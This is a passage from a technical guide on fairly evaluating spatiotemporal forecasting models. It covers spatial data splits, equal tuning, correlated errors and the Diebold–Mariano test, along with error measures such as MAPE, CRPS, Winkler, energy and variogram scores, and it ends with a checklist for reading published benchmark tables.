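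To test forecasts at unobserved sites, researchers should split the data by location as well as by time. Suppose the correlation between two sites $d$ km apart is $e^{-d/100}$. Estimating a value from a station 10 km away leaves 18% of the variance unexplained, while using a station 80 km away leaves 80%. Leaving out single stations in a dense network tests estimates from nearby stations. If the forecasts are meant for places far from any station, researchers should leave out whole regions, along with a buffer around them, and test on later dates.

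### Give every method the same tuning

In their simulations, Martin and colleagues tried 24 configurations of each network and 24 sets of ARIMA orders. They chose the best on validation data, then refitted each network from three random starting points (seeds). A study that copies an old ARIMA score does not tune its baseline.

BasicTS+ tunes each model until it performs at least as well as in its original paper. This prevents careless reruns from making established networks look less accurate than they are, but a simple baseline often has no well-tuned published score to match.

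Choosing settings on the test data makes any method look better than it is, and so does reporting only the best seed. If 24 configurations are equally good and their measured errors vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 mph, the best of them will look about 0.19 mph better than average. A method with only one configuration gets no such advantage.

A flexible method that clearly loses to a special case of itself is probably poorly tuned. For example, persistence is a special case of ARIMA, so an ARIMA model that does much worse than persistence needs refitting before anyone draws conclusions from it.

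Variation between random seeds can also make a ranking uncertain. On the chickenpox counts, DCRNN had an error of 0.525 and TDE-GNN had 0.533, each with a standard deviation of about 0.01 over ten seeds, so it is uncertain which network is more accurate. ARIMA's standard deviation is zero because fitting it involves no randomness, but its error would still change with a different test period.

### A million errors are not a million trials

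METR-LA's test period has 6,854 rows and 207 detectors, or about 1.4 million readings, but these are not independent trials. A storm affects many detectors for hours, so a model that handles storms badly makes thousands of related errors. A test that treated the readings as independent would find almost any difference between two models statistically significant. *Hopformer* (2026), which presents a forecasting transformer, warns that its overlapping training windows are "not independent observations", and the same applies to test windows.

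The precision of a comparison depends on the correlation, across time and sites, of the loss difference, which is one model's error minus the other's for the same reading. If this correlation is multiplied by $\phi$ with each time step, $T$ steps give as much information about the average difference as $T(1-\phi)/(1+\phi)$ independent steps. If the loss differences at every pair of sites have correlation $r$, $N$ sites give as much information as $N/(1+(N-1)r)$ independent sites.

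With $\phi = 0.95$, the 6,854 steps are equivalent to 176 independent steps. With $r = 0.2$, the 207 detectors are equivalent to 4.9 independent detectors, and adding more could not raise this above 5. If the two effects multiply, the 1.4 million readings are equivalent to about 860 independent readings.

Suppose one model's average error is 0.05 mph lower than another's, and the loss difference has a standard deviation of 2 mph. Treating the readings as independent gives a standard error of 0.0017 mph, so the lead is about 30 standard errors. If the readings are equivalent to only 860 independent ones, the standard error is 0.068 mph and the lead is less than one standard error.

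Monahan and da Silva's results show this effect in real data. They estimated that the winner changed at 35.3% of European stations, with a 95% interval of 22.1% to 47.6%. They computed the interval by resampling whole countries, because nearby stations had similar results. Treating the stations as independent would have given a narrower interval, roughly 31% to 40%. Based on the widths of the two intervals, the 425 stations provide about as much information as 54 independent ones.

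The standard way to compare two forecasts is the Diebold–Mariano test. For many sites, a simple version first averages the loss difference over all sites at each step, which accounts for correlation between sites. Call this average $d_t$ and its mean over the test period $\bar d$. The test statistic is

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/T}}, \qquad \hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\gamma_k,$$

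where $\hat\gamma_k$ is the estimated covariance between values of $d_t$ that are $k$ steps apart. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

$\hat V$ depends on the number of lags, $K$. People often use $K = h-1$ for forecasts $h$ steps ahead because the errors of an ideal forecast are uncorrelated beyond that lag, but real forecasts are rarely ideal, and their errors can stay correlated for longer. In the example with $\phi = 0.95$, using 11 lags for a twelve-step forecast gives $\hat V \approx 17\gamma_0$ when the correct value is $39\gamma_0$, so the standard error is a third too small. Resampling whole days or weeks is a useful check on the standard error.

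The test also assumes that the average loss difference is stable over time, which fails if one model is better in winter and the other in summer. It compares two sets of forecasts, so it doesn't account for variation between random seeds or the effects of tuning. Comparing many models at many sites requires a correction for the number of tests. After this correction, Monahan and da Silva found a significant difference in accuracy at only 83 of the 425 European stations. The methods may still differ in accuracy at the other 342, because the test can miss real differences when records are short.

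*Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of the test for panels of sites. One checks whether two methods are equally accurate on average across all sites, and another checks whether they are equally accurate within each group of sites. The second would detect a method that is more accurate than the other in cities but less accurate in the countryside.

### Choose error measures that don't mislead

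MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, is misleading when true values are close to zero. Forecasting 6 vehicles when 2 pass is a 200% error, while forecasting 204 when 200 pass is a 2% error, although both forecasts are off by four vehicles. Dropping zeros from the calculation doesn't fix the problem for counts of one or two.

MAPE also favors forecasts that are too low. If the count is equally likely to be 10 or 100, always forecasting 10 gives a MAPE of 45% and always forecasting 100 gives 450%. An alternative is WAPE, which divides the total absolute error by the total of the true values. In the vehicle example, WAPE is 8 divided by 202, or 4%.

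Percentage errors make even less sense on standardised data, where an ordinary reading is close to zero. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) leaves them out for this reason. MAE still works on standardised data, but when the variables have different scales, it can rank models differently than it would in the original units. On ETTh1, a record of measurements from an electricity transformer, Shao and colleagues found that the neural network Crossformer had a lower error than Autoformer on standardised data (0.456 against 0.483) but a higher error in the original units (1.83 against 1.74).

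Averaging over horizons can hide the fact that a model is better at some horizons and worse at others. At the station in Elche, XGBoost was worse than persistence one day ahead but better a week ahead, and its average improvement over the seven horizons was close to zero. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the forecast is for issuing a warning for tomorrow or planning for next week.

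### Score the spread as well as the centre

ARIMA and kriging produce a distribution, but point errors measure only the accuracy of a single value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the quality of the whole distribution. Its expected value is 71% of the MAE for a normal forecast with the right spread, and equal to the MAE for a single-value forecast. An ARIMA model with a well-calibrated spread could therefore have an MAE up to 41% higher than a single-value network's and still match it on CRPS. A fair comparison would give the network a spread too, for example from its errors on the validation data.

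Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the prediction intervals, which should be about 90% for a 90% interval. Average coverage can be correct even when the intervals miss too many readings at the busiest times. If they cover 60% of readings during four rush hours and 96% during the other twenty hours, the daily average is still 90%. Researchers should therefore report coverage by time of day and by site.

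Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. The Winkler score combines it with coverage, and lower scores are better. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the truth with probability $1-\alpha$, the score is the width $u-l$, plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance from the truth to the interval if the truth falls outside. A 90% interval from 50 to 70 mph scores 20 if the speed is 65, and $20 + 20 \times 5 = 120$ if it is 45.

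Besher and colleagues forecast daily COVID-19 cases in eleven Belgian provinces over 30 days. The table includes the kriging package GpGp and three neural networks that produce distributions: DeepAR, TimeGrad and the graph-based GCEN. The intervals are meant to cover 95% of values.

| Method | Coverage | Winkler score | MAE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GpGp | 100% | 7,381 | 118.5 | 499.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 98% | 447 | 61.4 | 44.3 |
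| GCEN | 86% | 563 | 55.2 | 42.2 |
| DeepAR | 82% | 489 | 65.0 | 48.3 |
| TimeGrad | 56% | 762 | 71.5 | 54.6 |

GpGp's perfect coverage comes from intervals that are far too wide. Its CRPS is over four times its MAE, so its single-value forecasts would have scored much better with no spread. TimeGrad's intervals are too narrow and miss almost half of the cases. These results are weak evidence about the methods themselves, because Besher and colleagues used default settings, one training run and a single 30-day period.

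### Score the sites together

A forecast can do as well as possible on all these scores at every site and still be wrong about the network as a whole. Suppose speeds on two roads always rise and fall together, and each is equally likely to be 10 mph above or below normal. One forecast treats the two speeds as independent, and another has them moving together. Both give the correct odds for each road, so CRPS scores them equally, but the first gives a driver who uses both roads a 25% chance of being slow on both, when the true chance is 50%.

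The energy score extends CRPS to many sites by replacing absolute differences with distances between whole lists of values:

$$E\lVert X-y\rVert - \tfrac12 E\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

Here $y$ lists the true values at all sites, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the joint forecast. The variogram score compares the true differences between sites with the differences the forecast expects:

$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\left(|y_i-y_j|^p - E|X_i-X_j|^p\right)^2.$$

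The weights $w_{ij}$ can emphasise nearby pairs. With $p=1$ and a weight of 1, the two-road example gives the following scores.

| Forecast | CRPS at each road | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads independent | 5.0 | 8.5 | 100 |
| Roads move together | 5.0 | 7.1 | 0 |

Besher and colleagues note that the energy score can be insensitive to errors in the dependence between sites. The variogram score detects these errors more clearly, but it misses any error shared by all sites. For example, adding 20 mph to every forecast doesn't change the variogram score, because the differences between sites stay the same. The two scores therefore work best together.

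Kriging supplies the joint draws these scores need, but separate ARIMA models and networks trained on quantiles need an extra step to link their errors across sites.

### Reading a published table

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Simple baselines | No persistence or historical average |
| Source of the scores | Baseline errors identical to those in an older paper |
| Inputs | Only the new model gets a longer history or the day of the week |
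| Units | Speed or count errors below 1, which suggest standardised data |
| Missing data | No explanation of how the authors treated zeros |
| Horizons | Only an average, or errors that don't grow with the horizon |
| Test period | A few weeks, or a single starting point |
| Size of the lead | Smaller than the variation between seeds or test periods |
| Percentage errors | MAPE and MAE pick different winners |
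| Distributions | Coverage without interval width, or a CRPS above the MAE |
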